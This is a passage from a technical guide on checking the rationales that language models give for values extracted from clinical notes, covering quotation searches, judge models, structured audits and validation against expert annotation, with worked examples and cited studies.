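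The step-by-step prompt lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Among the strongest, GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a 100-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Some weaker models lost more than 8 points. The other 13 models improved, ten of them by less than one point. Scores still fell when the researchers reran the tasks on four models with four differently worded pairs of prompts.

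To explain the loss relative to the answer-only prompt, the researchers examined the traces. Each model's loss was larger when the trace was longer and smaller when it contained more of the medical concepts in the source text. Traces that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the traces from three prediction and diagnosis tasks. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinician who reviewed a sample confirmed 97% of the unsupported claims that o3 had flagged, though this figure doesn't cover any that o3 missed. The review also found cases in which a model had treated a past condition as a current one, which would be a serious mistake in a registry.

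These are associations, and a model may write more because it is already going wrong, so shortening the trace might not help. Some of the loss may also come from answers that a program couldn't read, since the researchers excluded models with fewer than 90% valid responses from their analysis of medical concepts. The headline averages combine extraction with summarisation, so they don't give the size of the effect on database fields alone.

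In the same study, however, Qwen3-8B gave much better answers when it used the reasoning its developers had trained into it. This small open-weight model can run with that reasoning on or off. With the answer-only prompt, it scored 33.9 with reasoning off and 40.0 with it on. Adding the step-by-step instruction lowered those scores slightly, to 33.3 and 37.1.

Newer results mostly fit this pattern. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on extraction from whole documents. The reasoning versions did better with few exceptions, especially where the guidelines and templates were complex. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) got mixed results from a "think step by step" prompt, but raising the built-in reasoning effort from low to high reduced the average error from 9.56 to 8.23 points. In *Large Language Models in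 Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, GPT-5-mini reached at least 99% accuracy on every task at low reasoning effort. The weakness that Wu and colleagues found seems to have largely disappeared, at least for numbers in radiology reports.

Reasoning doesn't always improve results. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) found that turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's composite score for writing clinical notes from 0.515 to 0.454, with losses on all three data sources. The effects on DeepSeek-V4-Flash were smaller and mixed. These results may not carry over to extraction, because writing a note differs from filling a field and the scores came from automatic metrics. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested a prompt closer to what an auditor would want, which told the model to identify the information needed, quote the relevant entries, connect them to a conclusion and then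 answer. On 301 questions about health records, accuracy still fell as questions needed more steps, and the decline was not significantly different from the one without the instructions. Quoting first may still be worth doing for the record it provides.

Prompts written for a particular task have done better than a general instruction to think. *RadCoT* used a prompt modelled on how radiologists review reports, and it improved the detection of 1,170 real report errors across seven models. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026) had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own output, checking the fields against each other, the note and retrieved medical knowledge until the answers stopped changing. Accuracy on lung tumour stage rose from 68.0% to 83.3%. With this method, the audit record has to keep every round, because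 the final rationale may support a value that the model initially rejected.

Nobody can tell from these averages how a given prompt will affect a given field, so a developer should run the pipeline with and without the rationale on a sample that experts have already labelled, and compare the values field by field. If including the rationale lowers accuracy on tumour stage by two points, a checkable record may be worth that loss, but the registry should know about it.

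### Reasons written by a second model or a separate call

One way to avoid the loss is to extract the value alone, leaving the extraction prompt unchanged, and then request the supporting passage in a second call that includes the note and the value. The second call can also be used to search more carefully for evidence, as Zhang and colleagues did when they returned to the same guidelines and found better quotations than the model had first given.

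The drawback is that the second call has no access to the computation that produced the value. Suppose the first call answered "yes" to the three-line note because of line 3. The second call receives "yes", looks for the best support and returns line 1. That quotation is valid and supports the value, so nothing in the output shows that the first call wrongly relied on line 3. If the value is wrong, the second call may still find something that looks like a reason, because the prompt states that one exists. Using the same model for both calls doesn't help, since the second call has only the text it receives.

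Hiding the first value from the second call makes that call more useful, because it then has to find the relevant passages and reach its own value. A disagreement between the two values is a good reason to send the case to a person. But the second call gives a second opinion about the patient, not a record of how the first value arose.

A second model can also restructure the first model's trace. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.4 turned other models' diagnostic reasoning into graphs that link each clinical feature to the diagnoses it supports or counts against. The prompt required a verbatim quote from the trace for each link, so an auditor can search the trace for the quote. The prompt also included the correct diagnosis "for reference only", which could lead GPT-5.4 to make the reasoning towards the right answer look tidier than it was in the original trace. A pipeline that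 restructures traces should leave the correct answer out of the prompt and keep the original trace with the graph.

Rationales from a second model can also enter a pipeline through training. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), researchers trained smaller open-weight models on artificial clinic letters and step-by-step reasoning for each label, both written by GPT-5. The reasoning lets clinicians judge whether a letter supports its label. The researchers value it for showing clinicians why the model produced the label, but it may not do that. The small model has learned to write reasons like GPT-5's, and it could imitate them well while getting its labels in some other way.

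The table below matches forms of rationale to common uses. Every record should include which model wrote the rationale and whether the rationale came before or after the value.

| Use | Suitable form | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the text states outright, such as a diagnosis date | One quotation, before the value | Allow "none", or the model may quote something irrelevant |
| Fields that need a coding rule or a calculation, such as cancer stage | Structured steps: quotation, interpretation, rule, value | Each field needs its own template |
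| "Not documented" values | Short free text on what the model looked for | A reviewer has to read the note to confirm it |
| Finding out why a pipeline makes errors | Full reasoning trace from an open-weight model | Too long for routine review |
| The same, with a hosted model that hides its reasoning | Provider's summary | Omissions prove nothing |
| Adding evidence to values already in a database | Quotation from a separate call | It describes the value and can hide the original fault |
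| Explaining an entry to a clinician or patient | Free text with quotations | Readers may take it for the model's actual reasoning |

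## Checking rationales by program

A program can check part of a rationale before anyone reads it. Searching the note for a quotation takes almost no computation, so a pipeline can do it for every entry. Asking a judge model whether the quotation supports the value takes another model call. Rules that check structured steps need little computation, but somebody has to design the steps and write the rules for each field.

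### Searching for the quotation

The program first replaces every run of spaces and line breaks in the note and the quotation with a single space. It then checks whether the quotation appears in the note, exact and unbroken. Without the clean-up, it would reject a perfect copy of line 1 of the three-line note if the hospital's system had wrapped that line after "lesions". The positions it finds refer to the cleaned text, so the pipeline has to convert them to positions in the original note before storing them as evidence offsets.

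All three lines of the note pass, including the one about the father. "Liver metastases on CT" fails, although it is a fair paraphrase of line 1. A failed search shows only that the model didn't copy exactly. The model may have invented the passage, or it may have paraphrased, corrected a typing error or joined two sentences.

Under the protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study of AI in prostate MRI, a program replaces a value with null if it can't find the quotation by exact match. This keeps unverifiable values out of the data, which is reasonable for research. But the model must also return null when the records don't state a value, so the data set alone doesn't show which of the two reasons produced a null. A registry would do better to give failed quotations their own code.

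Some searches also accept near matches. Zhang and colleagues allowed quotations to differ from the guideline in details such as capital letters, dashes or list bullets, and accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the source in the same order. Looser matching made the most difference for weaker models. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations were exact copies, and another 23.9% passed once the program ignored formatting. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied exactly at least 99.5% of the time.

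Allowing ellipses in quotations is risky. Under these rules, "CT shows multiple … metastatic prostate cancer" is a valid quotation from the three-line note, even though nobody made that finding on the scan. With a recent model, a pipeline can probably require unbroken passages and let the model give several if needed.

Even an unbroken quotation can mislead if it starts in the wrong place. "Evidence of metastases" matches part of "no evidence of metastases" if the program ignores capitalization. A simple safeguard is to extend every match to the whole sentence before anyone assesses it. This would also show when "metastatic prostate cancer" comes after "Father had" and so describes the patient's father.

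### Asking a judge model about support

The judge model receives the field's definition, the value and the quotation, and classifies whether the quotation supports the value. It should not receive the note. If it could read all three lines of the note, it might use the liver lesions to confirm that "yes" is correct, and approve the answer even though the quotation given as evidence was about the father's cancer.

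A competent judge should accept line 2 as support for a "yes" and reject line 3. Its prompt also needs the coding rules, which determine whether line 1 is enough. If the quotation is only "metastatic prostate cancer", nothing shows the judge that the words describe the father, so it will probably accept them.

A judge can also give more than two verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used four: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. Most of the shortfalls they found were claims that included a detail missing from the quotation. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about daily low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave no starting time. A registry equivalent would be recording "stage IVB" and supporting it with a quotation that mentions only stage IV. Less often, the model overstated the strength of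 a recommendation, applied it to more patients than the source did, or presented an association as a cause.

Part of the problem was that the researchers had prompted the models for a short passage. When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with valid quotes that were fully supported rose for all fourteen models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and the quotations became about a quarter longer. The sample prompt in the audit record above specifies "one passage", so it can lead to the same fault whenever a value depends on two passages.

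The support rate also depends on the judge. For the same quotations from Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 73.5% of the claims as fully supported, GPT-5-mini 67.6% and Grok 4.3 53.6%. A support rate therefore means little without the name of the judge and its prompt, and a developer should compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts before relying on it. The same judge can also give different verdicts between runs, so Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three.

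### Quotations from 200 cancer trials

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on the same outputs. They took 200 randomised cancer trials from six major medical journals and gave three models the title and abstract of each. The models had to label each trial by whether it admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, or answer "unclear". In one condition they gave only the label, and in the other they also had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract, unless the label was "unclear". Each model processed every abstract three times in each condition, at the vendor's default settings.

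The correct labels came from two annotators who could consult the full articles. A program checked each quotation with the whitespace rule described above. All three models then judged every prediction that came with a quotation, seeing only the label and the quotation.

Requiring a quotation lowered coverage, the share of cases in which a pipeline gives a usable value. Coverage fell from 86.2% to 84.3% for GPT-5.2, from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 96.0% to 94.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of "unclear" answers rose by about two percentage points for each model, and Gemini 3 Flash also produced more outputs in the wrong format.

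The effect on the labels was mixed. Windisch and colleagues measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, calculated only on the cases that a model answered. Macro-F1 rose from 0.910 to 0.916 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.933 to 0.945 for Gemini 3 Flash. These small gains may come from the models declining to answer more of the hard cases. Claude Opus 4.5's macro-F1 fell from 0.828 to 0.777, and its accuracy by majority vote also fell significantly.

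The quotations were nearly always real, but the judges often found them inadequate. Each range in the last column covers the three judges:

| Model | Runs with a quotation | Runs with a valid quote | Valid quotes as a share of quotations | Predictions with evidence judged supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 83.3% | 98.8% | 73.8–78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
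| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.2% | 96.5% | 67.2–73.5% |

The models rarely invented quotations. At most 3.5% of the quotations they returned failed the search, and some of those may have been real passages with small changes. Only 83.3% to 91.2% of runs contained valid quotations, but most of the shortfall comes from runs with no quotation at all, largely because the model answered "unclear". Weak support was common, with the judges rejecting between 21% and 52% of the predictions, depending on the pair of models.

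Gemini 3 Flash had the most accurate labels and the worst quotations. In many cases it evidently gave the right label but quoted a passage that didn't support it. The task may have made this more likely, because a quotation supporting the label "both" has to show that the trial admitted localised and metastatic patients. An abstract may put those facts in separate sentences, but the format allowed only one unbroken passage.

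The two checks also differ in how well they filter out wrong labels. Keeping only predictions with valid quotes left macro-F1 almost unchanged, at 0.917, 0.946 and 0.774 for the three models. Keeping only those that a judge had approved raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, with the 0.856 coming from its verdicts on its own quotations. GPT-5.2's score also rose with every judge, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose with two of the three. A registry can therefore learn very little from a string search about whether a value is right, but a judge's rejection is a useful warning, even when the model is judging its own quotations.

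With GPT-5.2 as the judge, however, the filter would discard 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's predictions, most of them probably correct. Windisch and colleagues suggest sending rejected cases to people, which makes more sense than deleting them.

Some of the errors in this experiment were due mainly to the text the models were given. After reading the full articles, the annotators changed seven labels from "metastatic" to "both", because the abstracts had mentioned only metastatic disease. Most of the models' remaining errors were of this kind. An auditor who finds a wrong value with a good quotation should check whether the pipeline gave the model the document that contained the answer.

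### Rules over structured steps

A program can also check reasoning steps if they follow a fixed format. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write its reasoning in a format that resembles a log of a Python program. Each entry names a step from a short list made for the task and gives the step's inputs and outputs. No program executes the steps, so a step can involve any judgment the model can express in text.

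For the three-line note, a trace in a simplified version of this format might be:

```
find_passages(note) returned [line 1, line 2, line 3]
identify_person(line 1) returned "patient"
apply_rule(line 1, "consistent with" counts as involvement) returned yes
identify_person(line 2) returned "patient"
apply_rule(line 2, stage IV means distant spread) returned yes
combine(yes, yes) returned yes
```

A structured audit is a hand-written rule that a program tests on the trace. One rule could require an identify_person step for every passage the model found. This trace breaks that rule because it has no such step for line 3, even though the value is right. Another rule could forbid apply_rule on a passage about anyone except the patient, which would catch a model that labels line 3 "father" and uses it anyway. But if the model mislabeled line 3 as "patient", neither rule would detect the error.

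A pipeline can get some of the same benefit from ordinary output fields. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from notes. For each finding, the model returns its evidence, the section of the note, the person concerned and the assertion status, meaning whether the note affirms or denies the finding. A program could then reject any symptom that the model attributes to a relative.

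Leng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on example traces, many of them written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematical and medical problems, rewarding the model for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The reward did not depend on the content of the steps, so a trace that skipped a rule but still reached the right answer received the full reward.

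The main test used medical calculations. The model had to find measurements in a patient's note and combine them, using either a formula or a set of scoring rules. It got 83.6% of the formula problems and 43.2% of the rule problems right. The same base model, trained in the same way to write ordinary reasoning, got 75.9% and 38.4%, so the format didn't reduce accuracy here.

The audits worked on the rule problems and mostly failed on the formulas:

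| Problems | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy of failing traces | Accuracy of passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Rules | Rule outputs summed correctly | 20.3% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Formulas | Formula output well formatted | 22.0% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Formulas | Arithmetic correct | 49.0% | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A trace that skipped evaluating a rule was less than half as likely to end in a right answer as one that didn't. The audit is therefore useful for choosing cases to review, but more than half of the traces that passed were also wrong, so a pass is no reason for confidence. On the formulas, nearly half of the traces failed the arithmetic audit, but their answers were as accurate as the rest. The audit required exact equality, while the scoring accepted any answer within a set tolerance, so the audit probably flagged a lot of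 harmless rounding. The difference for formatting was not statistically significant.

Developers can use these audits without training a model. Leng and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 3.5 two worked examples and got similar results on the rule problems. Accuracy was 0.18 for traces without one evaluation step per rule and 0.43 for the others. The method was much less useful for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker model that went through all the steps but carried them out badly. Only 1.6% of its traces failed the same audit, although it got just 31.1% of the answers right.

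Writing rules for every field takes time, so the researchers also tried typicality audits, which learn from the traces themselves. A program reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, s₁ to sₙ, and fits a probability model to many such sequences without using the correct answers. In one simple version, the probability of each step depends only on the step before it:

P(s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

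The audit passes the most probable third of the traces, fails the least probable third, and leaves the rest unclassified. On the rule problems, accuracy was 0.57 for the traces that passed and 0.32 for those that failed. On the formulas it was 0.95 and 0.72, a much clearer separation than the hand-written audits achieved. Length may explain some of these gaps, because a longer trace multiplies more probabilities and so tends to score lower, and problems that need more steps are presumably harder.

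An unusual trace may be correct. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule problems, the more typical traces were less accurate, though not significantly. A model that makes the same mistake every time will produce very typical traces. In a registry, a typicality audit would tend to flag patients with rare histories, whose records may need an unusual sequence of steps.

### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

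The audits above can test whether a model dealt with every rule it listed. They cannot detect a relevant rule that the model left out, because that requires a reference to compare the list against. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such references in *RGDT-Bench* for tasks in which a model applies written rules to a case. The tasks covered policy questions, contract terms, administrative rules and basketball transactions under the league's rules. Six open-weight models produced 86,784 responses, each with a reasoning trace and a final decision.

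Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, listed the claims in each trace. It saw neither the reference nor the separate final decision, so it couldn't use them to fill gaps in the reasoning. An ordinary program then compared the claims and the decision with the reference in five checks. Applied to the three-line note, they would be roughly these:

1. **Rule use:** the trace applies the rule that governs each judgment, for example that "consistent with" counts as involvement.
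2. **Condition:** it states every required judgment correctly, including that the disease is the patient's.
3. **Evidence:** it backs those judgments with suitable passages, such as line 1.
4. **Aggregation:** it combines all the required judgments in the prescribed way and agrees with the final decision.
5. **Outcome:** the final decision is correct.

A response has complete grounds only if it passes all five checks. On average, 40.2% of the correct responses failed at least one, with rates from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for a small DeepSeek model. Problems with rule use contributed most to these failures, and more than a third of the incomplete responses failed at least two of the checks before the outcome.

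This standard is stricter than many auditors would want. In one contract case, the answer had to be negative if the evidence contradicted any listed condition. The model judged all three conditions correctly and based its answer on the one that the contract contradicted. That condition was enough to justify the answer, but Zhao and colleagues marked the grounds incomplete because the final step left out the other two. However, ignoring the aggregation check only lowers the average to 35.7%, so most of the gap has other causes.

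Explicitly requiring every condition, rule and piece of evidence in the prompt reduced the share of responses with incomplete grounds by only 2.0 percentage points in free text and 1.3 in structured fields, and neither change was statistically significant. A similar request produced better quotations in Zhang and colleagues' study, perhaps because the model only had to copy more text. Long excerpts lowered the share of responses with complete grounds by an average of 6.7 points compared with prompts that contained only the relevant passages.

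Judge models were poor at spotting the gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured how often an evaluator scored a complete response above an incomplete one when both had the right answer. Guessing would give 50%. The best of eighteen existing evaluators reached 57.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 56.0%. In one case, a rule required that a person had probably left the army because of a disability. The only facts given were that he had served and had lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged", then correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3.5-27B gave a probability of 0.98 that this reasoning was complete.

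The judges in the trial-abstract experiment gave useful verdicts, but their task was much easier than judging a long trace. They only had to decide whether one passage supported one label, and they could find a fault by reading the quotation. To notice that a long trace has left something out, a judge must first work out what belongs there. A pipeline will therefore probably get more useful verdicts by asking several narrow questions than by asking a judge to rate the whole rationale at once.

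Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on their labels. It scored 69.2% on the same comparison, but at its chosen threshold it caught only a third of the incomplete responses with correct answers. The five checks need a reference for each case, so a registry can't run them on new patients. They work best on a test set for which experts have written down the required grounds.

### Contrary evidence and missing evidence

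Suppose the three-line note had a fourth line, "MRI: liver lesions are benign haemangiomas". If a pipeline writes "yes" and quotes line 1, the note now contains serious evidence against that answer. The rationale would still pass both the string search and the judge, which isn't given line 4. Withholding the note stops the judge from finding its own support for the value, but also from finding evidence against it.

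The remedy is a separate call that gives the model the whole note and asks for the strongest passage against the value. The program can check that passage with the same string search and send the case to a person if it finds a match. *VERGE* uses the extraction prompt itself to handle one kind of conflict, telling the model to prefer the doctor's narrative when it conflicts with the templated symptom checklist. The rule is sensible, but the output doesn't necessarily show that a conflict existed.

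Checking quotations one at a time also reveals little about whether the set is complete. In *EviDx* (2026), a language model marked the passages that mattered for a diagnosis, and researchers confirmed that each was an exact part of the case text. Physicians then reviewed 100 cases and rated 507 of the 515 passages as relevant and useful, but they also found minor gaps in the evidence for 13 cases, which they could find only by assessing each case as a whole.

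Some values depend on several passages. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers and engineers who were building extraction instructions never got the model to count metastases across different sites and notes. A pipeline could instead ask the model to list each lesion with a site, date and quotation, and have a program count the entries. The string search would confirm every entry, but if two notes described the same lesion in different words, the program would count it twice.

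The hardest case is a value that is correct because the note contains no relevant evidence. Murin used one prompt that told the model to look for evidence first, assign a value only from what it found, and answer "not documented" if it found nothing and the field allowed that answer. A program can partly enforce this by requiring a quotation for "yes" and "no" and none for "not documented", but it can't confirm that the model looked properly.

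A keyword search offers some protection. If the pipeline writes "not documented" for the three-line note, a search for "metasta" or "stage IV" finds matches in all three lines, and the case goes to a reviewer. The same search would raise a false alarm if the note had only the line about the father, and it would miss metastases recorded as "secondaries in the liver".

Pipelines that require evidence usually exempt these empty values. Windisch and colleagues didn't ask for a quotation with "unclear", and *CONTEXT-PCa* requires one only when the value isn't null. If a model misses a metastasis and returns an empty value, none of the checks described here will catch the error. Requiring quotations can also make empty values more common, as the rise in "unclear" labels suggests. To find out how often models miss findings this way, a registry needs someone to read a sample of the "not documented"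 notes in full.

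## Validating rationales against expert annotation

An expert who reads those notes in full can also mark the passages that justify each value, and the registry can then compare the pipeline's rationales with these passages. The work is slow. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained four legal experts for a similar task in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. Each court decision took an expert about an hour, and the cost limited the main study to ten cases. Since the registry will also have few annotated documents, it should plan the comparison before anyone starts reading.

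### Annotating before seeing the model's output

The experts need written guidelines, and they should develop them on documents that won't appear in the test. For the metastasis field, they would have to settle whether "suspicious" counts, how much of a sentence to mark, and whether to mark one good passage or all of them. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, prepared their guidelines in two rounds. Two experts with doctorates in tax law read ten Italian tax judgments together, alongside a model's output, and agreed on how to score them. They then annotated ten more independently, compared results, and used the remaining disagreements to finish the guidelines. They started on the 50 test judgments only after that. Adjusting the rules on the test judgments would have made their agreement look better than two experts could achieve on new ones.

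Each expert should enter a value and mark the evidence before seeing what the model produced. An expert who first sees the model's "yes", with line 1 of the three-line note cited as evidence, will probably agree without noticing line 2. In the tax study, each expert read the judgment and listed the legal issues the court had decided before opening the model's list and matching the two. For each issue that matched, the expert also listed the relevant citations before looking at the model's.

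Two experts should independently annotate at least some of the documents. With only one expert's annotations, an auditor can't tell whether the model made an error or the question is one on which experts differ. Piccioli and colleagues had two experts annotate the same 20 judgments and then split the other 30 evenly between them, which is a sensible way to limit the work.

The registry should calculate the experts' agreement before they discuss their differences. The experts can then adjudicate, or settle on one reference answer, by discussion or through a more senior colleague. Adjudication removes careless mistakes, but it can hide a real ambiguity behind a single answer. Piccioli and colleagues therefore kept both experts' answers and scored the model against each. As a further check, they combined the answers. The model found 75.5% of the issues listed by at least one expert and 84.1%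 of those listed by both.

### How far two passages overlap

Two people rarely mark exactly the same words. Suppose an expert marks "multiple liver lesions consistent with metastases" in line 1, and the model quotes the whole line. An exact span match requires the same start and end, so it gives the model no credit. Counting words is more forgiving. If M is the set of word positions in the model's quotation and E is the set that the expert marked, then:

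Precision: P = |M ∩ E| / |M| = 6/8 = 0.75

Recall: R = |M ∩ E| / |E| = 6/6 = 1

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.86

The same formulas measure agreement between two experts. Swapping which expert is the reference exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, used both kinds of match on hospital discharge summaries. An annotator with a medical degree marked every passage in 150 summaries that supported one of the patient's diagnosis codes. A second medically trained annotator did the same for some of the codes in 13 summaries. Their F1 was 53 out of 100 for tokens but 32 for exact spans, so they often chose the same part of the text but drew the boundaries differently. The first annotator marked only 44% of the tokens that the second one marked, so the reference annotations probably miss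 a good deal of valid evidence, though 13 summaries are too few to say how much.

Gemini 2-Flash, the best of the language models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 30 on tokens and 22 on exact spans. These scores look less poor when compared with those of a second human, who reached only 53 and 32 on the small sample.

Adding examples from the human annotations to the prompt raised Gemini's token score from 27 to 54 for the high blood pressure code. Part of such a gain may come from the model copying the annotator's habits, including bad ones. For the code that records long-term use of anticoagulants, the score rose from 36 to 46, but the examples included aspirin and clopidogrel, which prevent clotting in a different way and have their own codes. A model that learned to quote these drugs as evidence for the anticoagulant code would agree better with the reference annotations but be wrong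 more often.

### When several passages are equally good

If two lines of a document both support the answer "yes", but the expert marks only the first and the model quotes only the second, every overlap score is zero. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset, MDACE, because it often had only one marked passage per code, so a model lost credit for quoting a second mention of the same disease. Their dataset has about 36 marked passages per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE.

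They also tried a looser match that counts the same words wherever they occur, which raised Gemini's token score from 30 to 37. The looser match helps when a note repeats itself, but it can't connect line 1 with line 2, which have no words in common. It can also accept the wrong repeat, as in the three-line note, where it would count the father's "cancer" as a match for the patient's.

A better reference records which passages are alternatives and which are needed together. For the three-line note, the expert would write down two sufficient sets, {line 1} and {line 2}. A rationale passes if it contains everything in at least one set, and its overlap score is its highest score against any set. For a cancer trial that admitted both patients with localised disease and patients with metastatic disease, with the two facts in separate sentences, the expert would write down one set containing both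 sentences, and a rationale that quotes only one would fail.

Experts won't think of every sufficient set in advance, so after the blind annotation they should review any model quotations that match nothing they marked. It helps to mix these with passages that colleagues marked, all in the same format, so that the experts can't tell which came from the model.

A model's rationale can differ from an expert's and still be sound, because two good arguments can lead to the same diagnosis. In *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called REACT from 511 clinical notes and 86 Chinese criminal rulings. Nine physicians annotated the notes and three senior physicians verified their work, while master's students in law annotated the rulings. All the annotators followed graphs that set out the reasoning steps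 for each disease or offence. For each step, they recorded a finding from the document, the conclusion it supported and why it supported that conclusion. Each finding could belong to only one step, so a model that used it at a different but equally sensible step would not get credit for it.

The models scored low. In the best result on clinical notes, GPT-4o matched the experts on the finding, the reason and the conclusion for 18% of the findings listed by either the model or the experts. On the rulings, the best figure was 3%. Chen and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it measures agreement with an expert's explanation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the remaining gap may come from valid reasoning that the experts' annotations don't include.

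REACT's annotators also changed the documents. If a note lacked a finding that the graph needed, perhaps because nobody had ordered the test, they added a plausible one. They rewrote some convictions as acquittals, since nearly all the published cases end in conviction. Complete reasoning paths are convenient for a benchmark, but a registry shouldn't fill gaps in its own test notes, because real notes have gaps and the pipeline has to return "not documented" for them.

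### High agreement and a low kappa

Experts can also give verdicts on rationales that the model has already produced. Suppose two experts independently judge the same 100 rationales:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 85 | 6 |
| Expert A rejects | 6 | 3 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.88. But two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. Agreement coefficients correct for this by estimating the agreement expected from chance, pₑ, and calculating how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the experts covered:

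coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form and differ only in pₑ. For kappa, it is the agreement that the experts would reach if each kept their own acceptance rate but gave out verdicts at random. Both accept 91%, so:

pₑ = 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836

kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27

AC1 rests on the assumption that experts guess only on some of the cases. If nearly all the verdicts are the same, the method takes this as a sign that there was little guessing. With two categories and an average acceptance rate of π:

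pₑ = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164

AC1 = (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.86

Kappa is low because experts giving random verdicts at these rates would agree 84% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. With 44 joint acceptances, 44 joint rejections and still 12 disagreements, both coefficients would be 0.76.

An AC1 of 0.86 shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, because two experts who accepted 91% of the rationales at random, without opening the notes, would get an AC1 of about 0.80 and a kappa of about zero. The auditor mostly wants to know whether experts can recognise a bad rationale, and the table is discouraging on this point because Expert B confirmed only three of Expert A's nine rejections.

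A validation report should therefore give all four counts, the raw agreement and both coefficients, along with separate agreement rates for acceptances, 2 × 85 / (91 + 91) = 0.93, and for rejections, 2 × 3 / (9 + 9) = 0.33, with confidence intervals. The interval for rejections will be wide because there are so few of them. The registry can narrow it by having the experts review extra rationales that failed the automatic checks, as long as it reports these separately from the random sample.

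### Legal issues in Italian tax judgments

Piccioli and colleagues tested a legal pipeline in this way. They used DeepSeek V3 to process 328,605 decisions of the Italian tax courts, for about $1,150 in total. One judgment may decide whether an appeal is admissible, whether a tax is due and who pays the costs. They therefore split each judgment into issues and had the model fill in a separate record for each:

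- the question, in a clause beginning with "whether"
- the outcome, and which party it favours
- the relevant facts
- the legal references, and why the judge cites the main ones
- the judge's reasoning
- a summary.

In one example, a court had to decide whether a snail farm that hadn't started producing could deduct VAT on a tractor. It ruled for the farmer, and the record lists the Italian and EU cases it relied on, with a reason for citing each group.

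Parties in these disputes cite a lot of law that the court never addresses, and a useful record leaves it out. The experts' guidelines therefore defined a legal issue as a question that the judge explicitly decides in the reasoning section by interpreting or applying a legal source. The judge also had to give enough argument to fill the record.

Before the comparison with experts, a filter removed citations that it couldn't find in the judgment. It first searched for the citation's text, ignoring spaces, capitals and punctuation. If that failed, it used a parser to convert the citations in both texts to standard identifiers and compared those. If that failed too, it looked for the citation's number with the right year within 100 characters of it. General principles such as proportionality have no number, so they had to appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 recognised principles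 that the experts had drawn up.

The model produced 264 citations for the 50 test judgments, and the experts classed 31 as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these, along with seven valid citations, cutting the hallucination rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. Twenty of the 31 hallucinations were cited as legal principles, and 12 of those were phrases that appear in the judgment but aren't legal principles. The two remaining hallucinations were court decisions with the wrong court's name. They passed the loosest of the three searches because their numbers and years happened to match ones in the judgment.

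The F1 scores below come from the 20 judgments that both experts annotated. The citation scores cover what was left after filtering.

| Comparison | Issues | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A with Expert B | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| Model with Expert A | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| Model with Expert B | 83.6 | 73.8 |

Expert A listed 47 issues and Expert B listed 37, all of which Expert A had also listed. The model listed 30, of which 28 matched an expert's. It missed far more issues than it added, partly because its prompt included an instruction to expect one or two per judgment. The model agreed with Expert B about as much as the experts agreed with each other, so some of its apparent errors are probably differences of opinion about where one issue ends and another begins.

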